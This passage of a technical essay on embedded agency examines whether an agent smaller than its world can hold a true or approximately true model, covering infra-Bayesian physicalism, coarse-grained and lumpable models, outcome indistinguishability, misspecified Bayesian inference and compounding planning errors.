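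To find itself, the agent applies the test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. Kosoy described to Filan an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent imagines that its program, given a red room as input, outputs "lift the left hand", and then imagines that it outputs "lift the right hand" instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, then according to the hypothesis the universe is running the agent's program with a red room as input, so the agent should expect to see one.

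The agent searches for itself in whatever universe chance has produced, using a description it already has, so it needs no coordinates or description of a camera. It can rule out being a clump of dust, since dust doesn't run its program. A simulation with a short address also loses much of its advantage. Kosoy and Appel think that attacks using such simulations would still be possible, but that the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

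In this theory, it matters whether the universe runs the agent's program on a given history, but not how many times. Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as two copies. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two, but it is less clear whether one computer counts as two if it does every calculation twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires. In the coin example, the universe runs the robot's program on both a history with heads and one with tails, and the theory does not need the figures of 2/3 and 1/3.

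The hypothesis must still contain the link between programs and physics. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify that link, and Kosoy answered that the prior would start with every possible link and the evidence would narrow them down. This would improve on a bridge rule if the right link took fewer bits to learn. Kosoy and Appel expected that it would, but had not proved any guarantee about how quickly their agents learn.

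The theory also doesn't make the world realizable in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. The bridge transform tests whether the universe is running a program by changing the program's output and checking whether the hypothesis allows the result. A single probability distribution doesn't allow such changes, so the transform gives the result that physics fixes the output of more or less every program and that all of them are always running. To get a useful answer, the agent must have no definite probability for the output. Its hypotheses must therefore be sets of distributions, or something similar, which the agent judges by their worst case. Kosoy finds this unsurprising, because she already thinks that an agent can't fully describe a universe it is part of.

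The theory puts a strange limit on what its agents can want. The bridge transform can show that the universe is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal further computations. If an agent wants some program not to run, such as one that amounts to a person suffering, that wish can't affect its choices, because the agent judges by the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can never count it as worse for more programs to run, a constraint Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. A selfish agent of this kind has to regard death as the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself as never harmful.

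Most people don't have such preferences, since we can imagine lives worse than no life at all. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, and find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists. Changing the mathematics can remove the principle, but hypotheses then stop behaving properly when the agent adds detail to its picture of the physics. A year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

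### Starting from the observer

Hutter and Kosoy both begin with a world and then look for the agent in it. In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) avoids the bridge rule by beginning with the observer's state at a given moment. He makes one assumption, that universal induction determines the chances of what the observer sees next, so they match the probabilities a predictor like Solomonoff's would give. These probabilities depend only on the observer's own state, so there is no need to locate the observer in a world.

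Müller then shows that to an observer with a long enough history, things will look as if there were an external world with simple laws that involve chance. He illustrates this with two observers, Abby and Bambi. Abby sees Bambi as part of her world and predicts what will happen to her. Bambi's own experiences depend only on Bambi's state, so Abby's predictions about them might be wrong. If Bambi has a long enough history, the probabilities agree and they share a world. Otherwise the probabilities may disagree, and Müller suggests there could be "probabilistic zombies", whose chances depend on who is observing them.

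Some cosmological models imply that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of brains that exist only for a moment but have memories like ours. If we have to locate ourselves among all the observers in the universe, we should apparently expect to be one of these brains. In Müller's approach, however, their number has no bearing on what we will see next. His later paper, *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), treats only momentary "self states" as fundamental, not lasting observers.

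Other work on these ideas has become more cautious. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) now admits that its first version sometimes presented proposed solutions as established results, and that it drew conclusions about personal identity that don't follow from the postulates. The current version describes the approach as an active research programme.

If Müller's assumption is true, a predictor that uses universal induction gives exactly the right probabilities, so it needs neither a bridge rule nor short laws to have a grain of truth. But this follows from the assumption and is not evidence for it. No program can compute those probabilities, so an agent made of ordinary matter could be an observer in Müller's sense and still be unable to compute them.

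## Can a coarse-grained model be exactly right about the things it describes?

So far the defender of the simple-laws reply has tried to give the agent an exact model of everything, down to the electrons in its camera. People manage without one by thinking about temperatures, tables and other people, and Demski and Garrabrant expect any agent smaller than its world to need high-level models too. The defender could therefore have the agent model only a few summary quantities, such as the temperature of each room in a house, and require only that this smaller world be realizable. Such a model is *coarse-grained*, meaning it leaves out microscopic detail. One of the agent's hypotheses must still give the correct probability to every sequence of temperatures, but it doesn't have to predict every pixel the agent sees.

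### Every summary has a true law

A correct hypothesis about the house's temperature exists if the laws of physics give a probability to every microscopic history of the house. The probability of a sequence of temperatures is the sum of the probabilities of all the microscopic histories that produce it. Any other quantity defined in terms of the microscopic state has an exact law for the same reason. The law for temperature also has a short description, because a program can contain the laws of physics, a definition of temperature and an instruction to do the sum.

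Adding up all the microscopic histories takes vastly more computing than simulating one. An embedded agent can use the exact law of the temperatures only if it has a way to calculate that law with less computing, ideally by going straight from today's temperatures to the probabilities of tomorrow's.

### Merging two states of a machine

Mathematicians have worked out when this is possible for *Markov chains*, which are systems whose probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. For example, a machine might be running smoothly (state 1), running roughly (state 2) or stopped (state 3). If we can hear whether it is running but not how well, our summary merges states 1 and 2.

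Suppose the machine has a 0.2 probability of stopping in the next minute, whether it is running smoothly or roughly. The merged description is then exact, however often the machine switches between the two running states, because switching doesn't affect when it stops. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate the general condition from a textbook by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. If we sort the states of a Markov chain into groups, the groups form a Markov chain of their own if and only if all the states within each group have the same probability of moving to any given group. A chain that meets this condition is called *lumpable*.

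Now suppose the machine stops with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2. For simplicity, suppose also that it never switches directly between the two states and always restarts a minute after stopping, with an even chance of running smoothly (state 1) or roughly (state 2). The longer it has been running, the more likely it is to be in state 1, since rough runs tend to end quickly.

| Minutes since restarting | Probability that it is running smoothly | Probability that it stops in the next minute |
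|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 19% |
| 5 | 95% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 10.1% |

We hear the same sound at each of these moments, but the correct forecast is different. A model that uses only the current sound has to give the same forecast each time. Its best choice is one in six, the long-run average rate at which a running machine stops, but this isn't the correct probability in any particular minute. The merged process therefore has memory, which the original machine did not.

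*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) explains that merging states typically destroys the Markov property, and *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) adds that some chains have no useful lumping, even if the model can remember a fixed number of past steps. Trying every grouping to find a good one isn't feasible, because even 20 states can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) offers a faster method, but it requires the original chain's full table of transition probabilities, which an embedded agent wouldn't have for its world.

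### Why symmetry helps

We can ask the same question about systems that aren't Markov chains. We can let a microscopic state evolve for one step and then summarize it, or summarize it first and then apply some rule to the summary. If some rule makes the two results always agree, Atay and colleagues call the summary a *level* of the system, with a closed description of its own. If no rule does, we can look for the rule that makes the disagreement smallest.

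Symmetry can make a coarse-grained model exact. Imagine 100 people who each hold one of two opinions. At every step, one person picked at random copies the opinion of another person picked at random. There are about 10^30 possible arrangements of opinions, but the number of people who hold the first opinion has only 101 possible values, and its current value determines the exact probabilities for its next value. When the split is 50–50, for example, the number changes at the next step with a probability of about 50.5 percent. Swapping two people doesn't affect these probabilities, so the agent needn't know who holds which opinion.

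Suppose the same people now sit in a circle and copy only their immediate neighbours. If each side sits together in one block, only the four people at the boundaries can change their minds, and the split has a 2 percent chance of changing. If the opinions alternate around the circle, both of each person's neighbours disagree with them, so the split is certain to change. The number on each side no longer determines the odds, so the agent has to know who sits where. Gas molecules are more like the earlier group, since they are interchangeable and mix freely, but real people are more like the group in the circle.

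### The smallest exact summary

An agent can make a summary exact again by remembering more of the past. For the machine that stops with probability 0.1 or 0.5, the agent only needs to remember how long the machine has been running. *Computational mechanics*, a branch of the theory of random processes, generalizes this by grouping together histories that lead to the same probabilities for everything that comes later. These groups are the process's *causal states*. *Causal blankets* (2020) describes them as the coarsest summary of the past that keeps all of its predictive power. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), a model built from them stores less information than any other model that predicts equally well. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a version for processes with inputs, which suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

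A smallest exact summary always exists, but it can still be large. Our machine has three states, yet the sound it makes has infinitely many causal states, because each length of run gives a different forecast. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) notes that causal states can even form a fractal or a continuum. For our machine, the agent can avoid an infinite list by tracking one number, the probability that the machine is running smoothly, and updating it every minute. For a house, the same method would need a probability for every microscopic state that fits the temperatures so far, which is the calculation we wanted to avoid.

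The definition also ignores the computation needed to work out which causal state the process is in. A few hundred bits of output from a cryptographic generator determine the causal state, but no agent with a feasible amount of computation can identify it.

Computers are a more encouraging case, because engineers design them so that microscopic detail doesn't matter. To predict a calculator's display, we need to know which keys somebody pressed but not where the electrons are. Atay and colleagues call a level *informationally closed* if, once we know its current state, knowing the microscopic state wouldn't help us predict its next state. *Software in the natural world* (2024) proposes that closed levels in nature resemble software in this respect. If tables, cells or economies were closed levels, an agent could model them exactly without modelling their atoms.

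A closed level can still take a lot of computation to predict. The bits in a computer's memory form an almost perfectly closed level, but ignoring the electrons doesn't shorten the program's calculation. Similarly, even if an agent could ignore all the underlying physics, it would be no closer to predicting other agents as capable as itself.

### Treating detail as noise

The defender can still make a weaker claim, that the agent may be able to treat any detail it can't tell from noise as noise, and that its model will then serve its purposes as well as a true one would. For example, a coin toss depends on how fast the coin spins and how high it flies, but someone who can't measure these loses nothing by calling the result random.

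A theorem supports this idea. It comes from Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, which appeared in 2009. Suppose that each morning brings a set of weather readings x, drawn from a fixed distribution, and that it then rains with probability g(x). The function g may be arbitrarily complicated. The agent wants a simple model h to use instead, and it has a family of *tests*, which are functions that turn the readings into a number between 0 and 1. The model passes a test f with error ε if

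|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over all mornings. For example, if f is 1 on windy mornings and 0 on others, the model passes if it predicts the right share of days that are both windy and rainy, to within ε.

By the theorem, for any g, any family of tests and any ε above zero, there is a model that passes every test in the family. We can build this model by combining some of the tests, and the number we need depends only on ε, not on the complexity of g.

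One of the proofs shows how to build the model. The procedure starts by predicting a 50 percent chance of rain every day. Whenever the model fails a test f, the procedure adds or subtracts ε times f(x) to reduce the error, then sets any prediction below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between h and g by more than ε². This difference starts at no more than 1/4 and can't fall below zero, so the procedure ends after fewer than 1/(4ε²) corrections, or fewer than 2,500 when ε is 0.01.

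*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to define a good probability forecast. Each test examines either a record of what really happened or a fake record, in which a computer chose each outcome at random using the model's probabilities. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a family of tests if every test in the family gives a positive result about equally often on the two kinds of record.

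Their main illustration is a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient test can tell the halves apart. They say that a 50% forecast for everybody is then the best understanding anyone could feasibly have. If the outcomes became random overnight, no feasible observer would notice.

A model of this kind can also be a good basis for decisions, even if the agent never has a true hypothesis. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses tests that compare two rules for choosing, such as taking an umbrella whenever that minimizes expected loss under the model and taking one whenever the sky is grey. If the model passes, the difference between the rules' average losses is nearly the same in reality as in the model. The first rule's average loss is no higher than the second's under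 the model, so it can't be much higher in reality.

### What the theorem leaves the agent with

The guarantee is weaker than realizability. Trevisan and colleagues stress that h need not agree with g on many inputs, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their result can also be seen as a way to learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would expose. In their example, the model has a log loss of one bit per person while the true law has none, so the model is not a grain of truth.

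The theorem also allows serious errors about rare events. Suppose that on one morning in 10,000 the readings announce a hurricane. With an error of 0.01, a model that gives the hurricane no chance at all on such mornings still passes every test, because the mistake changes the averages by at most 0.0001. Reducing ε to below 0.0001 would fix this, but the limit on the number of corrections would rise from 2,500 to more than 25 million. (How much damage small errors do over a long life is a separate question.)

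If the family contains every test that a circuit of s logic gates can carry out, the model needs a larger circuit, of roughly s/ε² gates. This increase seems hard to avoid. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, cite a proof that any model that uses the tests only as building blocks, without looking inside them, must run them a number of times proportional to 1/ε². Trevisan and colleagues also prove that for every size s there is a function g that no model of size s can imitate well enough to pass a somewhat larger test. They choose g to be too complicated for circuits of size s but not for slightly larger ones, so g itself can serve as that test.

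An agent that uses nearly all its computing power to run its model is guaranteed only that the model will pass much simpler tests. If it set the model aside and spent the same power looking for patterns, it might discover that something it had treated as noise was predictable.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows, however, that every g has some model that passes tests far larger than itself. Suppose we allow much larger tests each time the model grows. Whenever the model fails one, we add a correction that reduces its squared difference from g by a fixed amount. This can happen only a limited number of times, so at some size the model must pass all the larger tests. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which fixes the model's size first and then picks a g that makes models of that size fail.

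But nobody can choose the size at which this happens, because it depends on g. For readings of n bits, an error of 0.1 and tests as large as the hundredth power of the model's size, Dwork and Tankala's theorem guarantees only that the model has at most about n^(10^300) gates. A small model might be enough in the agent's world, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The agent must also find the model. At each step of the proof, it has to find a test that the current model fails. The simplest method, which Dwork and colleagues describe, is to try every test. This is easy for a list of a thousand tests but hopeless when the tests are all circuits of even a few hundred gates. The theorem is therefore most useful to an agent that cares about a short list of patterns.

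### A world that reacts to the model

Outcome indistinguishability is defined for a fixed distribution of situations and outcomes. That is reasonable for rain, which doesn't depend on the forecast, but an embedded agent's predictions and actions can change what it is trying to predict.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The map has no fixed g to imitate, because each map leads to a different road. Less hostile reactions also cause trouble. For example, drivers will fill a side street if a navigation app predicts that it will be empty.

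The agent's actions also change which situations it meets. Suppose it built its model while driving in the city, where one trip in a thousand involved icy roads, and then moved to the mountains. The averages in the theorem were over city trips, so the model may have passed every test and still be entirely wrong about ice.

Dwork and colleagues describe a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that check a record of forecasts against outcomes, such as whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Suppose a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass a given test with at least a certain probability, whatever the true probabilities were. Sandroni proved that some forecasting method passes with at least that probability without knowing them, even if nature chooses each day's chance of rain as time goes on to make the forecaster fail. But passing a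 test guarantees much less than knowing the true probabilities. If rain and sunshine strictly alternate, a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes a test that only compares each forecast with the overall frequency. A test that checked odd and even days separately would catch the mistake, but only if the agent thought to use it.

The model may also need far more gates if the observer can query it. Dwork and colleagues consider four kinds of observer: those who see only the outcomes, those who also see the forecasts for those cases, those who can request a forecast for any case, and those who can read the model's code. The limit of about s/ε² gates applies to the first two. If the observer can make q queries, the limit grows to s times q raised to a power proportional to 1/ε². With ten queries and an error of 0.1, the factor multiplying s is about 10^100, ignoring constants.

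Tests that take little computation can require a model that takes a lot. Suppose, for example, that some outcomes depend on how many groups of five mutual friends there are in a social network. Counting them directly is slow, but an observer can get the same number by counting the groups of four mutual friends among each person's friends, adding up the results and dividing by five. An observer who can query the model about groups of four can therefore check its answers about groups of five with little effort. Once the model gets those right, the observer can use them to check groups of six, and so on. A model that passes all these tests has to do calculations that none of the tests could do without querying it. Dwork and colleagues prove a result like this on the assumption that counting such groups is as hard as computer scientists believe.

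An embedded agent that checks its model by querying it is an observer of this kind, and so are other agents who can consult the model, as the builders consulted the map.

### Neighbours who notice what the agent ignores

Other agents can also make the ignored detail matter. Suppose half the envelopes in a large stack contain $100, and markings on the outside show which ones, but in a code that the agent's tests can't detect. The agent's model gives each envelope an even chance of holding the money, so the agent is willing to pay $40 for one. A neighbour who can read the code sells the agent only the empty ones.

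After losing $40 several times, the agent could learn the rule that envelopes from this neighbour are empty, which is correct and takes little computing. But its original model was right only as long as nobody acted on the markings. The neighbour needn't be more powerful than the agent. With an error of 0.01, the agent's model may take thousands of times as much computing as the tests it is sure to pass, and a neighbour with the same resources can use all of them on a single test, which the model may then fail.

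A new device can make a coarse-grained model inexact. The temperature of a room follows a simple law until somebody installs a sensor that measures the speed of one molecule and switches on a heater if the speed is above some limit. The next temperature then depends on that molecule's speed, which the current temperature leaves out. Whether a summary such as temperature is a closed level therefore depends on everything that interacts with the system it describes, and can change when somebody builds something new.

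### When two models disagree

An agent that uses high-level models usually has several. Demski and Garrabrant picture them as networks of probabilities at different levels of accuracy. The agent lacks the resources to use the most accurate one all the time, so it must decide when to switch between them. Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance on this.

If all the models were exact, they couldn't contradict each other. A coarse model that gives a 30 percent chance of rain and a detailed one that gives 80 percent can both be correct, because the detailed model uses more information. But the detailed forecasts must average 30 percent across all the cases that share the same coarse description, or at least one of the models is wrong.

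Real models often contradict each other. For most purposes, engineers treat water as a continuous substance, and in that model a speck of dust in a perfectly still drop stays where it is. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown looked through a microscope at tiny particles in water and saw them jittering constantly. Albert Einstein explained in 1905 that molecules were knocking them about. The continuous model is false, but it is still the right one for designing a pipe. Yet an agent that used Bayes' rule to compare it with the molecular model on Brown's observations would have to give it up for good.

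Demski and Garrabrant point out that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or may mean that one of the models needs serious revision. The agent has to work out which, and this is especially difficult when its goals depend on the model that fails. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. An agent with the goal of keeping caloric inside a house would face an *ontological crisis* when it learned that there is no such fluid, because it would have to decide what its goal meant. Demski and Garrabrant also see an advantage in high-level goals, because people can go on caring about their friends however much physicists change their minds about atoms.

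### Where the rescue works

A coarse-grained model comes closest to being exactly right for something like a thermostat in an empty house. The room contains roughly 10^27 molecules, so chance variations in their average energy are only a few parts in 10^14. The next temperature depends on the current one, the weather outside and the heater, and takes very little computing to predict. The thermostat's model is not exactly right, because the molecular details it leaves out stop mattering only in the limit of infinitely many molecules, but no test the thermostat could run would expose the error. The same is true for an agent that tracks the planets, uses a calculator or studies a large population whose members mix freely.

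An exact coarse-grained model tends to grow when there are other agents around. If people live in a house, its temperature depends on when they turn up the heating, so an exact model of the temperature has to include them. It also has to include what their actions depend on, such as their plans, the price of gas and what other people tell them. An agent that keeps adding whatever affects the temperature ends up trying to predict minds that do as much computing as its own. It can stop at any point and treat the rest as noise, but its model is then only approximately right, and only as long as nobody exploits what it leaves out.

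## How well does an agent do with a model that is only approximately right?

An agent that stops adding detail to its model and treats the rest as noise has no true hypothesis. Weather forecasters know their equations are simplified, but their forecasts are still useful. A defender of the simple-laws reply could therefore give up on realizability and argue that an agent does almost as well without it. Whether that is right depends on which guarantees still hold when every hypothesis in the agent's class is wrong.

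### Almost as good as the best hypothesis

Demski and Garrabrant compare hypotheses to experts, and the relative guarantee behind that comparison holds even if no hypothesis in the agent's class is true. It limits how many more bits the agent can lose than any hypothesis in the class. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^(−100), the limit is 100 bits over the agent's whole life, which averages 0.0001 bits per observation over a million observations.

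The bound guarantees a small loss only if some hypothesis in the class predicts well. After N flips of a coin, Laplace's rule has lost at most log₂(N+1) bits more than the best fixed bias, which is about 20 bits more for a million flips. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, the best fixed bias is one half, which loses a million bits over those flips even though the true law loses none.

### Where beliefs settle

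The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs when no hypothesis is true. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution μ, then under some technical conditions the beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to μ in *relative entropy*,

D(μ‖h) = Σ μ(x) log₂(μ(x)/h(x)),

where the sum is over the possible results x of one observation. This is the average number of bits per observation that h loses beyond what the true law loses.

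Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 25 percent or that it is 75 percent, and the true chance is 60 percent. On average, predictions from the 75 percent hypothesis lose 0.08 bits per flip more than predictions from the true chance, and those from the 25 percent hypothesis lose 0.40 bits more. After a thousand flips, the agent is practically certain that the chance is 75 percent. From then on it forecasts heads with 75 percent confidence, although heads comes up only 60 percent of the time.

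If a coin is fair but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 75 percent or 25 percent of the time, the two are equally close to the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75 percent, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, heads and tails typically differ by around 100, which makes the odds 3^100 to one, or about 5 × 10^47, in favour of one hypothesis. But the difference keeps returning to zero, with probability one. The agent therefore swings forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other, although an even mixture of the two would give the correct probability of 50 percent.

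Berk's result also needs at least one hypothesis with finite relative entropy from the truth. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) notes that the known convergence results all fail if the prior gives all its weight to hypotheses for which this quantity is infinite. An agent that is sure an ordinary coin has either two heads or two tails is in this situation. Once it has seen one head and one tail, both hypotheses have a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

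### Flips in growing blocks

The observations may also never settle into a stable pattern. Suppose a coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. A very short program generates this sequence, but an agent that uses Laplace's rule never learns it.

At the end of each long block, about two-thirds of all the flips so far match that block. The agent therefore starts the next block by giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't come up in it. Its forecast improves as the block goes on, but it takes a third of the block to get back to one half. This repeats in every block, so the agent guesses wrong on about a third of all flips, and each run of wrong guesses is twice as long as the one before.

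The relative guarantee holds throughout. After ten blocks, or 1,023 flips, the best fixed bias is about 2/3 in favour of tails, which loses 0.92 bits per flip, and the agent's total loss is at most ten bits more than the total for that bias. Berk's theorem doesn't apply because the flips aren't independent. The closest bias keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent follows it.

### When extra hypotheses do harm

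An agent can fail even when its observations are independent and its class contains a fairly good hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) simulates a regression problem in which the agent predicts a number Y from a list of other numbers X₁, X₂ and so on. In each of the agent's models, Y is a weighted sum of the first p numbers on the list plus bell-curve noise with the same variance for every data point. The agent considers every p from 0 to 50, and its prior favours small values.

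In the simulated data, Y was 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise, so the best model had p = 4. The amount of noise depended on a simulated coin that Grünwald and van Ommen tossed for each data point. If it landed tails, they drew the X's at random and added noise with a variance of 1/20. If it landed heads, they set Y and all the X's to zero. These easy points fit the correct formula perfectly.

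Standard Bayesian inference gave most of its weight to models with far too many terms, predicted Y with large errors, and overstated the accuracy of its predictions. It recovered only with very large samples, and allowing p to go up to 100 delayed the recovery. In a control experiment where the noise had a variance of 1/40 everywhere, it performed excellently, and the additional models made no difference.

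The failure occurs because averaging hypotheses can produce a forecast whose spread varies with the X's, even though each hypothesis has the same noise everywhere. For example, many complicated formulas with little noise might all give about zero when the X's are zero but disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is then sharp when the X's are zero and spread out everywhere else, as the data are. The mixture therefore gets a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the complicated formulas. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. It harms an agent that wants a good estimate of Y, but not one that cares only about log loss.

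They repair the method by making the agent learn more slowly. Before applying Bayes' rule, the agent takes the probability each hypothesis assigned to the data and raises it to a power η between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, picks the η that would have given the lowest loss on past data if the agent had made each forecast with a single hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. A mixture of hypotheses that forecasts better than any one of them therefore brings no advantage. In a version of the problem with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. In the main experiment it needed about twice as much data as in the control to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

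Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause problems, and that nobody knows how often real data behave this way. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a Bayesian's stated margins of error become unreliable when the model is wrong, and in general no single learning rate corrects them for every quantity. Suppose a faulty sensor records each flip of coin A twice and each flip of coin B once, and the agent counts every record as a separate flip. Its 95 percent interval for A's bias will contain the true value only about 83 percent of the time. A learning rate of one half corrects this exactly, but makes the interval for B too wide.

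### Good forecasts of the wrong things

Demski and Garrabrant also note that, without realizability, an agent's estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad even if its predictions have a low log loss. Suppose a machine pays out a trillion dollars on one day in a million, and the agent's best hypothesis puts the chance at one in two million. On average, it would take almost 10,000 years for this hypothesis's total log loss to exceed that of the true probability by one bit. Yet the agent would value the machine at half a million dollars a day, when the correct figure is a million.

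The agent may also be wrong about *latent variables*, which are quantities it can't observe directly. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high and all the agent's hypotheses treat thermometers as accurate, the agent can predict every reading correctly and still be wrong about the room's temperature. If it is told to keep the room at 20 degrees, it will keep it at 18.

An approximate model can also be wrong about causes. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. An agent with no hypothesis about air pressure may conclude that the falling needle causes the storm. Its forecasts will be good until it tries to prevent a storm by holding the needle up, because the storm will come anyway.

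### How small errors grow

The barometer example shows why an agent can predict well and still act badly. The relative guarantee, like the guarantee for realizable worlds, doesn't cover actions the agent never takes.

Even a model that is nearly right about every action can mislead an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose that at each step, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε in total variation. We can then imagine running the model and the world side by side so that they separate at each step with a probability of at most ε. After t steps, the probability that they have separated is at most εt. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the reward at step t is off by at most εt. Over T steps, the total error is at most about

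ε(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2.

With ε = 0.001, the limit is 5 out of a possible 100 when T = 100, and 500 out of a possible 1,000 when T = 1,000. Planning ten times as far ahead makes the limit a hundred times larger.

The actual error can come close to this limit. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a walkway. Its model assigns zero probability to falling, but the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step and can't climb back. The model then overestimates the total reward by about 4.9 over 100 steps and by about 368 over 1,000. If the robot could climb back within ten steps, the error over 1,000 steps would be about 10. The effect of a small error in the model therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from the consequences.

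Choosing between plans adds to the problem, because an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value its model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth exactly 50, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 66.

### Learning to act with a slightly wrong class

Many reinforcement learning agents learn to estimate how much reward will follow from each position instead of predicting the next state. The estimate can be a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that describe the position. The hypothesis class is then the set of all possible weightings. Simon Du, Sham Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang proved in 2019 that learning can take exponentially long even if some weighting is nearly right everywhere.

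A maze with 40 forks in a row, each with a left and a right branch, illustrates their argument. It ends in about a trillion rooms, one of which contains a reward of 1. About 11,000 features are enough to describe the positions so that, wherever the reward is, some weighting of the features at each stage estimates every position's value to within 0.1. So the class is nearly right whichever room has the reward. But the descriptions are the same wherever the reward is, so an agent that finds one room empty learns nothing about which of the others has the reward. It has to try about half the rooms on average, as in the earlier twelve-digit password example.

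If some weighting were exactly right and the agent knew this, existing algorithms would find the reward after fewer than half a million failures. An error of 0.1 in the class is therefore enough to make the problem infeasible.

In 2020, Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz showed a more encouraging result for an agent that chooses a single action from a large set. Testing a few well-chosen actions is enough to find one whose reward is within about ε√d of the best, where ε is the error of the class and d is the number of features. With 11,000 features, √d is about 105. An error of 0.1 then gives a useless guarantee, but an error of 0.001 guarantees a reward within about 0.1 of the best, ignoring constants. So a slightly wrong class can be good enough if its error is small compared with 1/√d.

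### What a competent agent must know

We can also start from an agent that acts well and ask how accurate its model must be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this for a world with finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. Its goals can have several subgoals, such as reaching the workshop and then pressing a button. For every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance.

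Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that handles 51 subgoals with δ = 0.1 must have the probability right to within about 0.11. With 5,001 subgoals, it must be right to within about 0.01.

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. The agent can press a red button and aim for some action to succeed at most k times in its next n tries, or press a blue button and aim for more than k successes. A competent agent picks whichever outcome is more likely. As we raise k, its choice changes from blue to red near the number of successes it should expect, so we can infer the action's probability of success from where the switch happens.

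Richens and colleagues also trained agents on random experience in a world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and the error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can see only in part, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

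The theorem allows serious gaps in the agent's knowledge. An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a model of the transition probabilities. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, such as the robot's fall, the limit on the model's error with 51 subgoals is about 0.007, so the agent may not know that the transition exists. The limit falls to 0.001 only when the agent can handle more than 2,000 subgoals. This fits the earlier calculation, where the risk of falling hardly mattered over 100 steps but mattered a great deal over 1,000.

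These results support the view that approximate models are enough, since even a very competent agent needs only an approximate one. But they assume competence and don't show that an embedded agent can achieve it. Its world contains other agents that learn, so the probabilities it faces change over time. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can have this kind of guarantee only where it is feasible to learn how the world works, and that elsewhere it must keep learning as it acts.

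### Agents that never finish learning

According to the *big world hypothesis*, an agent that is much smaller than its world should never stop adjusting its approximate solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this from embeddedness. Its agents live in worlds like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its eight neighbours'. Such a world can carry out any computation, and an agent in it is a program that runs in a finite patch of cells. However large the patch, its memory is finite, so there are patterns of behaviour the agent can't produce.

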